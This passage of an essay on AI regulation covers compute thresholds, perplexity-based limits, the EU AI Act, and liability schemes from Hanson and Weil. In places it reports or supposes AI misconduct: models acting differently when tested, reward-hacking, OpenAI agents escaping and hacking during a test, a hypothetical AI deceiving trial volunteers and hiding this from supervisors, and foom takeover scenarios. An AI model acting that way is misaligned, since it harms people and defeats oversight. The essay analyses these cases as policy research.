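|---|---|---|
| Training an image classifier, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 8.5 years |
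| Lowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Using a model, at the slower rate of 32% a quarter | 4.7 | 3.0 years |
| Using a model, at the average rate | 13 | 1.8 years |

So "a few years" is a fair summary, although it could mean two or eight.

A regulator could raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Frontier training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a rising threshold would continue to apply to only a few rich firms. But it would also exempt models with abilities that had seemed alarming two years earlier. If the regulator keeps the threshold fixed, it has to supervise a growing number of firms.

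Narayanan and Kapoor add that licensing would make some risks worse by leaving fewer models in use. If thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in it exposes all of them, and its developer has outsized influence over what people read and believe. They would rather have academics, companies and non-profits build and test advanced models. Those groups might find more flaws, but more people would also have access to dangerous abilities.

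### Testing for danger directly

Regulators could base rules on what a model can do instead of on computing power. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, and Anthropic's proposal depends on testing it. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might meet, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. As models improve, they also get better at noticing fake data and obstacles that look planted.

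OpenAI's own results are less discouraging than that sounds. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well only for the test. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests could rank models even where their estimates of how often each would misbehave were wrong. But a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe would want to know about one rare act, and a ranking of average behaviour helps little with that.

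### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track a different measure, perplexity, which is how well a pretrained model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct token at position *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

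Pachocki reported that GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

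Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but argued that perplexity alone is a poor basis for a limit because it measures only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. He compared OpenAI's perplexity figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

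| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. IT之家 also reported Kaplan's warning that developers could game the measure or respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are flawed, that training can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, so the limit might encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

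Pachocki had conceded several of these points, writing that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, and that companies use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The figures he published came from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that the proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

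The table counts strongly against using perplexity as the sole trigger, but neither company proposes a sole trigger. Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Perplexity could be one more gauge, with the advantage that models do not max it out as they do ordinary benchmarks.

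Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a deeper objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki says much the same. A limit at 0.70 would therefore rest on the general expectation that something important will happen near that score. That may be a sensible reason to slow down, but a regulator would struggle to defend the exact figure in court.

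### Defining self-improvement

Kaplan and Pachocki want to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. To ban it, a law would have to define when it has begun. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work and takes part in more than 90%. Anthropic would already comply with a law that forbade AI to lead most of this work, but a law that forbade AI to take part would make nearly all of it illegal.

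The speed of progress could also trigger regulation, but it is hard to measure. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so a law triggered by a doubling in the rate of progress might or might not have applied. METR's Ajeya Cotra still judged that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, so people can sometimes apply a vague standard to uncertain evidence.

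Pachocki doubts that the share of automated work is the right measure. He thinks the largest jump may come from AI research on one problem, better pretraining methods, possibly as soon as 2027. If he is right, a company could automate very little of its work and still cause the acceleration that the law was meant to prevent.

### The company and the use

Ball thinks compute thresholds will become outdated and would regulate companies instead of models. A company has accounts, managers and an address, and it remains the same company when it changes its training method. An inspector can ask who may switch a model off and whether anyone has practised doing it. But this approach does not cover a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model, and a government still has to decide which companies are dangerous enough to supervise. The rules must then say what those companies should look for,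 so the problem of testing remains.

Governments can also regulate how AI is used. The physicist Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers rules for applying AI within a country broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks traditional regulation is much weaker against development at the global frontier. A hospital regulator knows what a wrong diagnosis looks like and can demand evidence before doctors rely on a model. Rules on use are less suited to catastrophic harms. Someone who uses AI to make a plague is already committing a crime, and a system that escapes during a test may harm people before it has any authorised use.

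OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July 2026, and it is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers such escapes. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption covers companies' internal tests.

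The text also supports the opposite view. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. On a narrower reading, the duty begins only once a model is on the market. If the lawyers who favour the broad exemption are right, Europe's strongest powers over AI do not cover the period when a new and poorly understood model first runs.

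The act's duty to report serious incidents has a similar weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the duty depends on how "serious incident" is defined, and recommends a broad reading to keep regulators informed. The definition refers to incidents that lead to death, serious damage or other listed harms. An escape that hurt nobody may therefore go unreported, though regulators would want such a warning.

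### How rules could raise the risk

A rule that addresses the wrong problem may increase risk as well as waste money. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post, tells four short stories about how this could happen. In one, a safety researcher is worried about a new model's unexplored abilities, but the regulator will not approve the model until she fixes its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, which she considers minor. The rules predate the danger she fears, so her manager orders her to set that concern aside and work on the approval.

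In another story, a small group wants computing power for a harmless experiment to understand how models work. The regulator refuses, but approves large requests from military contractors whose applications fit its forms. In a third, America bans advanced AI in a panic. Researchers move abroad, and within four years the danger returns in countries less interested in safety. In the last story, a licensing law outlaws useful open models. Everyone then has to buy from a few AI companies, which grow powerful enough to dictate to the government.

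The post presents these as illustrations, some of them mutually exclusive. They show how rules could backfire but don't establish how often that happens. Alice's story is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on bad luck or corruption. Any company with a fixed safety budget will spend it first on what the law requires. Amodei made nearly the same complaint about fixed lists of requirements.

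Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments are likely to get AI regulation wrong because politicians have little incentive to prevent a global catastrophe. Most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election. Politicians have stronger incentives to help organised groups at home and to build weapons. He notes that governments strictly regulated civilian nuclear technology while racing one another to build bombs, and he expects regulation of private AI to leave military AI similarly free to advance.

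Tabarrok also doubts that campaigners can control what politicians do with their warnings. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Tabarrok's larger example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Environmentalists fought for the law, but he says it now slows the move to clean energy because it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms. This example shows that a safety law can end up obstructing its own purpose, though it doesn't establish that the country would have been cleaner without the law.

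### What an imprecise rule can still do

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know how badly it can go. He expected regulatory capture himself, but compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people who think disaster is almost certain may demand rules that others would consider more dangerous than AI, because those rules could lead to totalitarian government or put officials in charge of technical work that companies do better.

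Much of the disagreement between the two sides comes from different estimates of how dangerous AI would be without the rule. Suppose a law removes a quarter of the risk from AI but adds 5 percentage points through its side effects. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 80%, the law cuts it by 20 points and adds 5, lowering it to 65%. If it starts at 10%, the law cuts it by 2.5 points and adds 5, raising it to 12.5%. The two sides could therefore agree about how well governments work and still disagree about whether the law makes people safer.

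They need not disagree about every law. Kokotajlo favoured requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to justify their safety claims, so that nobody could build a very powerful system in secret. Such a rule would give outsiders a chance to notice dangerous behaviour that legislators had not identified in advance, which partly answers Hayek. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would similarly avoid heavy regulation now while building the government's ability to regulate later. This is a good response to Collingridge's dilemma, provided that a serious warning comes before any catastrophe.

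A compute threshold can also be useful if it determines only which developers must run tests or file a report, because a mistake then causes some unnecessary paperwork or leaves one model unchecked. The EU's AI Act allows for such mistakes. The Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous. A threshold that determines who may build a model has to be much more accurate.

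Several imperfect defences can also work better than one. Ball gave Wiblin the example of companies that make DNA to order. If they screen every order longer than 50 units, a terrorist can order pieces of 49 and join them together. Ball would screen orders anyway, and add intelligence work and monitoring for outbreaks. If three such defences each stopped 80% of attacks independently, only 0.8% would get through. The true figure would be higher, because an attacker who can evade one defence is more likely to evade the others. Ball accepts some remaining risk because he thinks a government able to stop every attacker would have to intrude massively on private life.

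The targeting problem is also easier than it looks because few firms are at the frontier. Inspectors can find the handful of companies able to pay for the largest training runs without a perfect definition, and new abilities usually appear at those companies first. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the abilities will spread within a few years, but that delay can be valuable if people use it to build defences.

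Some sceptics accept all this in principle and then oppose each actual bill. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, finds this puzzling in writers who agree that AI could kill thousands or millions of people and that targeted rules are necessary. Ball is an exception. He opposed one California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 but supported another, SB 53, a year later because newer models had impressed him. Others oppose any rule that might slow their country down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that each country that drops its safeguards for fear of its rivals makes the race more dangerous for every country, including itself.

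One reader asked Tabarrok why, if governments think only as far as the next election, anyone should trust companies that think only as far as the next quarter. He answered that owners care about the distant future because it affects the price they can sell for today. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But the buyer of a farm can test the soil, and suffers if it is bad. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought anything from the company, and its share price will reflect the danger to them only if something makes the owners pay for the harm.

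## The case for competition and liability law instead of state control

Liability law is the usual way to make owners pay for harm. The economist Robin Hanson thinks liability law and competition will control AI better than a regulator would.

### Why Hanson trusts competition

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson says that large organisations supply today's AI and test it in detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage it does. He expects many organisations to keep supplying many AIs. Customers will abandon a product that cheats them, and victims will sue its maker. Makers and customers therefore roughly choose the values implicit in how an AI behaves, and they mostly bear the consequences if they choose badly. Rival AIs of similar ability limit what any one system can do, unless they join forces, which a later section examines.

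On this view, the worst failures would resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners. They would be bad for the people involved, but the rest of the world would usually survive. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require it to carry insurance.

Hanson developed the comparison with managers in "AI Risk, Again", a March 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Owners cannot watch everything their managers do, so managers take some of the gains for themselves. Competition between organisations keeps this loss tolerable. Hanson thinks people could also tolerate AIs that took two or four times as much. For example, if managers now take 5% of what a business produces, AIs might take 20%, and the owners would keep 80% of a much larger output.

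*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that large organisations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, and that AIs will be far more intelligent than any organisation people now control. Hanson answers that economists who study managers and employees have not found that cleverer employees are harder to control. This is weak evidence because these economists have studied only humans, who differ from one another in intelligence much less than a superintelligent AI might differ from its owner.

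Hanson's argument also depends on change being gradual enough for people to correct their mistakes. He thinks engineers learn to control a technology mainly by working with real examples of it, and that people in 1500 could have done little to prepare for twentieth-century weapons. He would rather leave most safety work until the problems are concrete. He fears that a slowdown meant to allow time for safety research would end up halting progress.

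### Sharing laws instead of values

Many AI safety researchers want to give machines human values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, an October 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that this is the wrong priority. He asks the reader to imagine having to retire to another country. A sensible person would choose one with low prices and neighbours who respected her property, and would not look for weak and stupid inhabitants or study surveys of their values. Hanson thinks people should judge robots the same way, especially once robots are so capable that humans have little left to sell them.

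Robots would need a reason to respect the property of much weaker people. In the Quillette essay, Hanson points out that working adults could already try to kill all the retirees and take their possessions. He thinks the threat of punishment and social disapproval does more than kindness to prevent this. The attackers would also worry that a successful attack would make the next one easier, and that they might be its victims. If robots relied on the same law to keep the peace with each other and with humans, they would have a similar reason to leave humans alone.

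But a powerful group can protect its own property and still rob outsiders. European settlers in America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. Hanson's 2010 Overcoming Bias post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, suggests making this less likely by having humans and robots live intermingled, so that alliances of shared interest include both, and by having the law treat them as alike as possible. This might work while robots depend on institutions that also protect humans. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* raises the harder case of an AI that destroys the courts and the army, after which dissatisfied customers could not switch to a competing product.

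Shared values would be better than shared law if engineers could achieve them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares trading with the world economy to living in an economy that wanted above all to please you. A reader of Hanson's post added that engineers who could make a robot obey the law could presumably give it other good values too. Hanson's plan does require less of engineers, because a robot that cares nothing for people may still keep the peace, but only while somebody can punish it severely enough for breaking it.

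Even if every robot obeyed the law, people without savings or insurance could face a catastrophe. Hanson notes that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn their keep. Unlike horses, people can own property, but most people today own little of what an AI economy would run on. If AI took most jobs suddenly, he writes, most humans might starve unless they received enough charity. He proposes insurance that would pay out in that event from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as hardware, energy and land.

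### His complaint about total control

Robots' values may also change over time. In his 2014 article "Regulating Infinity", Hanson expects more conflict between generations as lives lengthen and change speeds up. He counts AIs among humanity's descendants. Some futurists feared that these descendants would share almost none of our values, and Hanson describes their preferred solution as "a complete totalitarian takeover of the world" by a superintelligent computer. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wanted to install a "Gardener" over the entire universe to protect human values from competition.

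Hanson compares this with the years around 1900, when many people heard that large-scale central control had become efficient and that nations without it would fall behind. Some nations became totalitarian. In 2014, he thought that humanity could not coordinate well enough to control how values change, and that the benefits might not outweigh the drawbacks. He is also wary of world government.

The comparison is partly unfair. Hanson himself reports that these futurists thought a computer would probably seize power suddenly whatever anyone did, and they wanted to make sure it ruled well. Someone who expects no sudden takeover has much less reason to want a Gardener. And not everyone who fears misaligned AI wants a machine to rule. Barnett's treaty would stop anyone from building one.

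### A price on near misses

In *Foom Liability* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson describes a sudden AI takeover, which he calls "foom". An AI assigned to improve itself finds a secret innovation that raises its abilities by many orders of magnitude across a very wide range of tasks. It becomes an agent that makes and pursues its own plans, and its values change radically. Its owners do nothing until it can hide its plans or fight them off, and then it kills everyone.

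Hanson put the chance of this far below 1%, because so many unusual things would have to happen together. But he wanted a policy that would help greatly if he was wrong and do little harm if he was right. He reasoned that there should be many near misses for every complete disaster, in which an AI tries to deceive its owners and fails, or escapes but lacks the ability to do much damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would take precautions that also made the disaster less likely.

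A near miss has to hurt somebody. When a reader on Overcoming Bias asked for a definition, Hanson said that the responsible party must have had a duty to avoid the harm, that an AI must have played a part in causing it, and that at least one of eight conditions must have been present:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
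- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

The liability would be strict, meaning that the owner pays even if she was careful. American law already treats people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers this way, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. The damages would be

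*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims and *N* is the number of the eight conditions that contributed to it. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) illustrates the formula with a hypothetical AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so *H* is $10 million. Suppose lawmakers have set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 3, and a court finds that four conditions are met: the AI acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks and deceived people, and its owner monitored it negligently. The owner then owes $20 million × 3⁴, or $1.62 billion.

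Lawyers would fight over every condition, because removing one would reduce the bill to $540 million and adding one would raise it to $4.86 billion. The fixed sum, *M*, matters most when an AI does something alarming but causes little harm. With six conditions and $100,000 of harm, the owner would owe about $7.4 billion, compared with $73 million if *M* were zero.

Hanson's critics also found a way to game the formula. If two AIs split the wrongdoing in the drug trial, so that each did half the harm and met two of the conditions, two separate cases would cost their owners only $270 million in total. To prevent this, a court would need the power to treat the two cases as one. Even so, Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about foom than Hanson is, wrote that he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

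### Weil's change to tort law

Weil, who works on tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, would use the same principle but calculate the damages differently. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that under current American law a developer is clearly liable only for negligence. The victim must prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a driver runs someone over in a large car, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to ask whether a company should have released a poorly understood model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so a company could follow every established practice and still release something dangerous. Weil therefore wants strict liability too.

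He would add punitive damages for disasters that could have happened. Suppose the jury in the drug-trial case decides that using this AI created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in addition to $100,000 in compensation.

Hanson's formula would give a similar total if *F* were about 3.2, but the two methods can go wrong in different ways. A company can read Hanson's list in advance, though the multiplier may have little to do with the real danger. Weil's award depends directly on the danger, but the jury has to estimate it, and if it chose 2% instead of 0.2%, the extra damages would be $20 billion. Weil replies that any regulator also has to estimate the risk, and has to do it earlier. By the time a jury hears the case, the AI has failed and people know more about how it fails.

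American courts would probably resist awards of this size. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and under Weil's proposal, victims would receive punitive damages of 200 times their losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. State courts and legislatures could drop the malice requirement, as Weil suggests, but the constitutional limit would still apply.

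### Debts that no court can collect

After a large enough catastrophe, the victims may be dead and the firm bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the firm less beforehand. A firm that can pay at most $50 billion loses the same amount whether it does $50 billion of harm or $5 trillion, so the threat of an ordinary lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the additional harm. Weil and Hanson try to solve this problem by making firms pay for near misses, while they still have the money.

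This works only if near misses are common enough. According to Weil, if 1,000 near misses occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable one. If only 10 occur, punitive damages can do little about the most extreme risks. The table shows how many near misses would be needed to charge a firm for the full harm if the firm and its insurers could pay $50 billion each time and courts valued a life at $10 million.

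| Catastrophe | Cost | Near misses needed for each catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 2 |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 200 |
| 8 billion deaths | $80,000 trillion | 1.6 million |

Liability could therefore cover a very large industrial accident, perhaps a million deaths, but not extinction. Charging a firm for only part of the expected harm may still be enough to make it take precautions. If the firm could remove the risk by spending $1 billion on safety, an expected penalty slightly above $1 billion would persuade it to spend the money. A partial charge fails when the only effective precaution is to give up a product worth much more than the expected penalty.

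Companies might respond by hiding near misses. Hanson answered that a company cannot be sure which ones will be discovered, so the way to avoid being caught is to prevent them all. But hiding them may be cheaper than preventing them, especially when the victims do not know that an AI was responsible. Another reader suggested letting employees profit from exposing their company, which would make secrets harder to keep.

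A different objection is that a truly dangerous AI would give no warning, because an AI clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to wait until it was sure to succeed. Hanson replied that if near misses are rare, lawsuits will be rare too, and the rule will have only a modest effect on the industry. That is a good answer to the concern that liability would stifle AI, but it doesn't reassure people who fear foom.

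The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives Hanson some support, because he expected this kind of failure to come before anything worse. It shows that some AIs misbehave before they are powerful enough to get away with it, though a more capable AI might behave well until it was that powerful.

Weil also concedes, in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. For example, a filter that stopped an AI from lying to drug-trial volunteers might leave the AI's hidden aims unchanged. Weil would therefore base punitive damages heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the catastrophic risk. Juries would find that even harder to judge than the size of the risk.

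Both men would require insurance. Under Hanson's plan, anyone at substantial risk of liability would have to prove that they could pay. Weil would increase the required cover as a model's dangerous abilities grew. A developer without an affordable policy or enough capital of its own could not release the model, and he admits that this is partly regulation in advance. Insurers would in effect license AI, but a developer that one insurer turned down could try another, which is some protection against an official with a grudge. Regulators would still have to estimate how much harm each model could do to set the amount of cover, so they would face the targeting problem again.

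Insurance can also make a firm careless, because someone else will pay for its mistakes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how insurers can counter this tendency, and discusses an industry's immaturity and its founders' overconfidence as part of the problem. Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that product liability has great costs and only partial benefits, and can raise prices so much that people stop buying worthwhile products. This criticism applies less to catastrophes, whose victims may never have bought the product and so had no chance to avoid it.

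### How fast is too fast?

Hanson's case depends on AI advancing in many small steps at many firms. If it does, failures will probably be small before they are large, and no single AI will overpower the rest. His opponents' case requires either that one system pull far ahead or that dangerous AIs hide their aims until it is too late, but it does not require fast progress everywhere.

Hanson himself expected AI to progress very slowly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several. He saw nothing unusual about the AI boom of the time compared with earlier ones, and said he would be very surprised if any broadly experienced AI researcher thought the field was close to human-level AI. In March 2023 he still expected AI to transform the economy sometime in "the next few centuries".

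By 2026 these forecasts looked badly wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AIs could often complete very large software projects when the results were easy to check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees estimated AI made them four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The update acknowledges that they probably overestimated the effect, but the increase is large. Kokotajlo, a rival forecaster, did much better. His interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called the predictions in his 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like "frighteningly accurate".

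Hanson's prediction that progress would not be "lumpy", his word for arriving in a few large jumps, has held up better. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* described AI as having become a little more useful every month for years, despite wild swings in opinion. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was a fairly large jump in late 2024, but competitors copied the method within months. Foom would require one firm to keep a decisive innovation to itself, and no firm has yet done so.

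Even so, steady progress can undermine Hanson's argument if it is fast enough. Suppose two firms improve steadily at the same rate, with one six months ahead. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Courts would have trouble keeping up too. A three-year lawsuit would end after three doublings at the slower rate and 36 at the faster one. Hanson himself expects the whole economy eventually to double every few months. Judges might use AI to work faster, but they could still be awarding damages for an old model's failure after several more powerful models had been released.

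### Giving everyone the technology

If safety depends on rivals of similar ability, giving more people access to the best AI may help. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard makes this argument against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He points out that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm. Regulators who want to guarantee safety therefore have to keep the public from using the full model and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies would still have the full version, which is much more powerful.

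Howard thinks this imbalance would be immensely dangerous. Anyone who wanted power would try to steal a model, train one or get a job controlling one, and the few groups that succeeded might become more powerful than any state. A licensing board that decided who could build the most powerful technology on Earth might become the most powerful group in the world. He would instead regulate how people use AI, make them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models, so that experts everywhere could look for dangers and build defences.

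The imbalance is real, but companies can also create it without regulation. Anthropic kept Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public although no law required it to. OpenAI's agents did their hacking while the company was still testing them, which weakens Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Howard also believed there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%.

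Open models give attackers the same tools as defenders, so Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would be more selective. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they harm and preferring ones that do not put a central authority in charge. Examples include secure software, clean indoor air and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions.

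In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin argues that people can govern themselves where defence is easy, but where attack is easy they live in constant danger and may accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them. He contrasts seafaring islands, which tend towards trade and democracy, with the open steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered.

To illustrate this, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus, and pocket testers detect it. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester finds the virus nearby and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak dies away within two months. The arithmetic is plausible. If each patient would normally infect three others, and filters halved that to 1.5, then preventing 60% of the remaining infections would reduce the number to 0.6. The outbreak would shrink with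 each generation of cases, without Bostrom's freedom tags or a lockdown.

Defences take time to build, however. The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, so people would also have to slow the dangerous technologies. In response, he supported liability first, because it is general enough to still apply as technology changes. He would divide liability between users, who decide what an AI does, and the companies that develop and supply the AI, which have more money. He also suggests making the owners of equipment pay if an AI hijacks it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its computers, whoever built the AI.

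If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. Consumer computers would be exempt. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so the bodies could not keep a favoured company running while they shut down its rivals. But the design still gives a few officials enormous power, since any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

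Armies would be the hardest to restrain. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and like Tabarrok, he expects safety rules to exempt them. Liability has a similar gap because, as Weil points out, the law generally shields governments from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. Buterin's chips could in principle stop an army's computers along with everyone else's, but a government with its own chip factory could order chips without the lock.

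## The case that state control is itself a catastrophic risk

A government that could switch off all AI except its own army's might be impossible to remove. Some writers therefore count state control itself as a catastrophic risk. Caplan made the general argument long before modern AI existed, in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

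### Why totalitarian states did not last

Caplan uses "totalitarian" to mean a government that tries to remake how people think and behave, and uses terror on a massive scale to do it. He estimates that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, about 65 million of them in Mao's China. They also made other disasters more likely, because anyone who pointed out a looming problem seemed disloyal. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But these governments could be very effective once the leader took a problem seriously. Stalin's government, for example, built nuclear weapons remarkably fast.

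The worst totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell in under 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and China began to relax soon after Mao's death in 1976. Caplan thinks this was mostly luck and that totalitarian rule is not bound to be short. Hitler had no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while their policies starved millions of people. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

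The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because new leaders were unwilling to go on as before. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let people criticise Stalin, which demoralised the party. Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union collapsed. In China, Deng Xiaoping let farmers work for themselves. Caplan argues that their colleagues could have prevented much of this by promoting only hardliners or, in Deng's case, by killing him.

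The new leaders had lost faith partly because freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to have seen this. A regime can shut out foreign influence, as North Korea has, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas. After a few generations it may be so backward that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state that coexists with free ones therefore has to choose between leaders who may lose faith and an economy that falls behind.

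### How a world tyranny could last

New technology could solve the problem of succession. Caplan suggests that a regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep doubters out of the party, or extend its leader's life so that it rarely needed a successor. He doubts that better surveillance of the public would make a tyranny last much longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat came from secret sceptics near the top.

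World government could remove the other limit, the existence of freer countries. Officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible, and the regime could stagnate without another country overtaking it. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, might be nearly as stable.

Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years.

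| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

He admits that these figures involve guesswork. If the risk were the same every year, 5% over a thousand years would be only about 0.5% a century. The estimates for world government matter more to the argument about regulation. Someone who accepts them and thinks a thousand-year tyranny is as bad as extinction should want a world government only if it would cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points or more.

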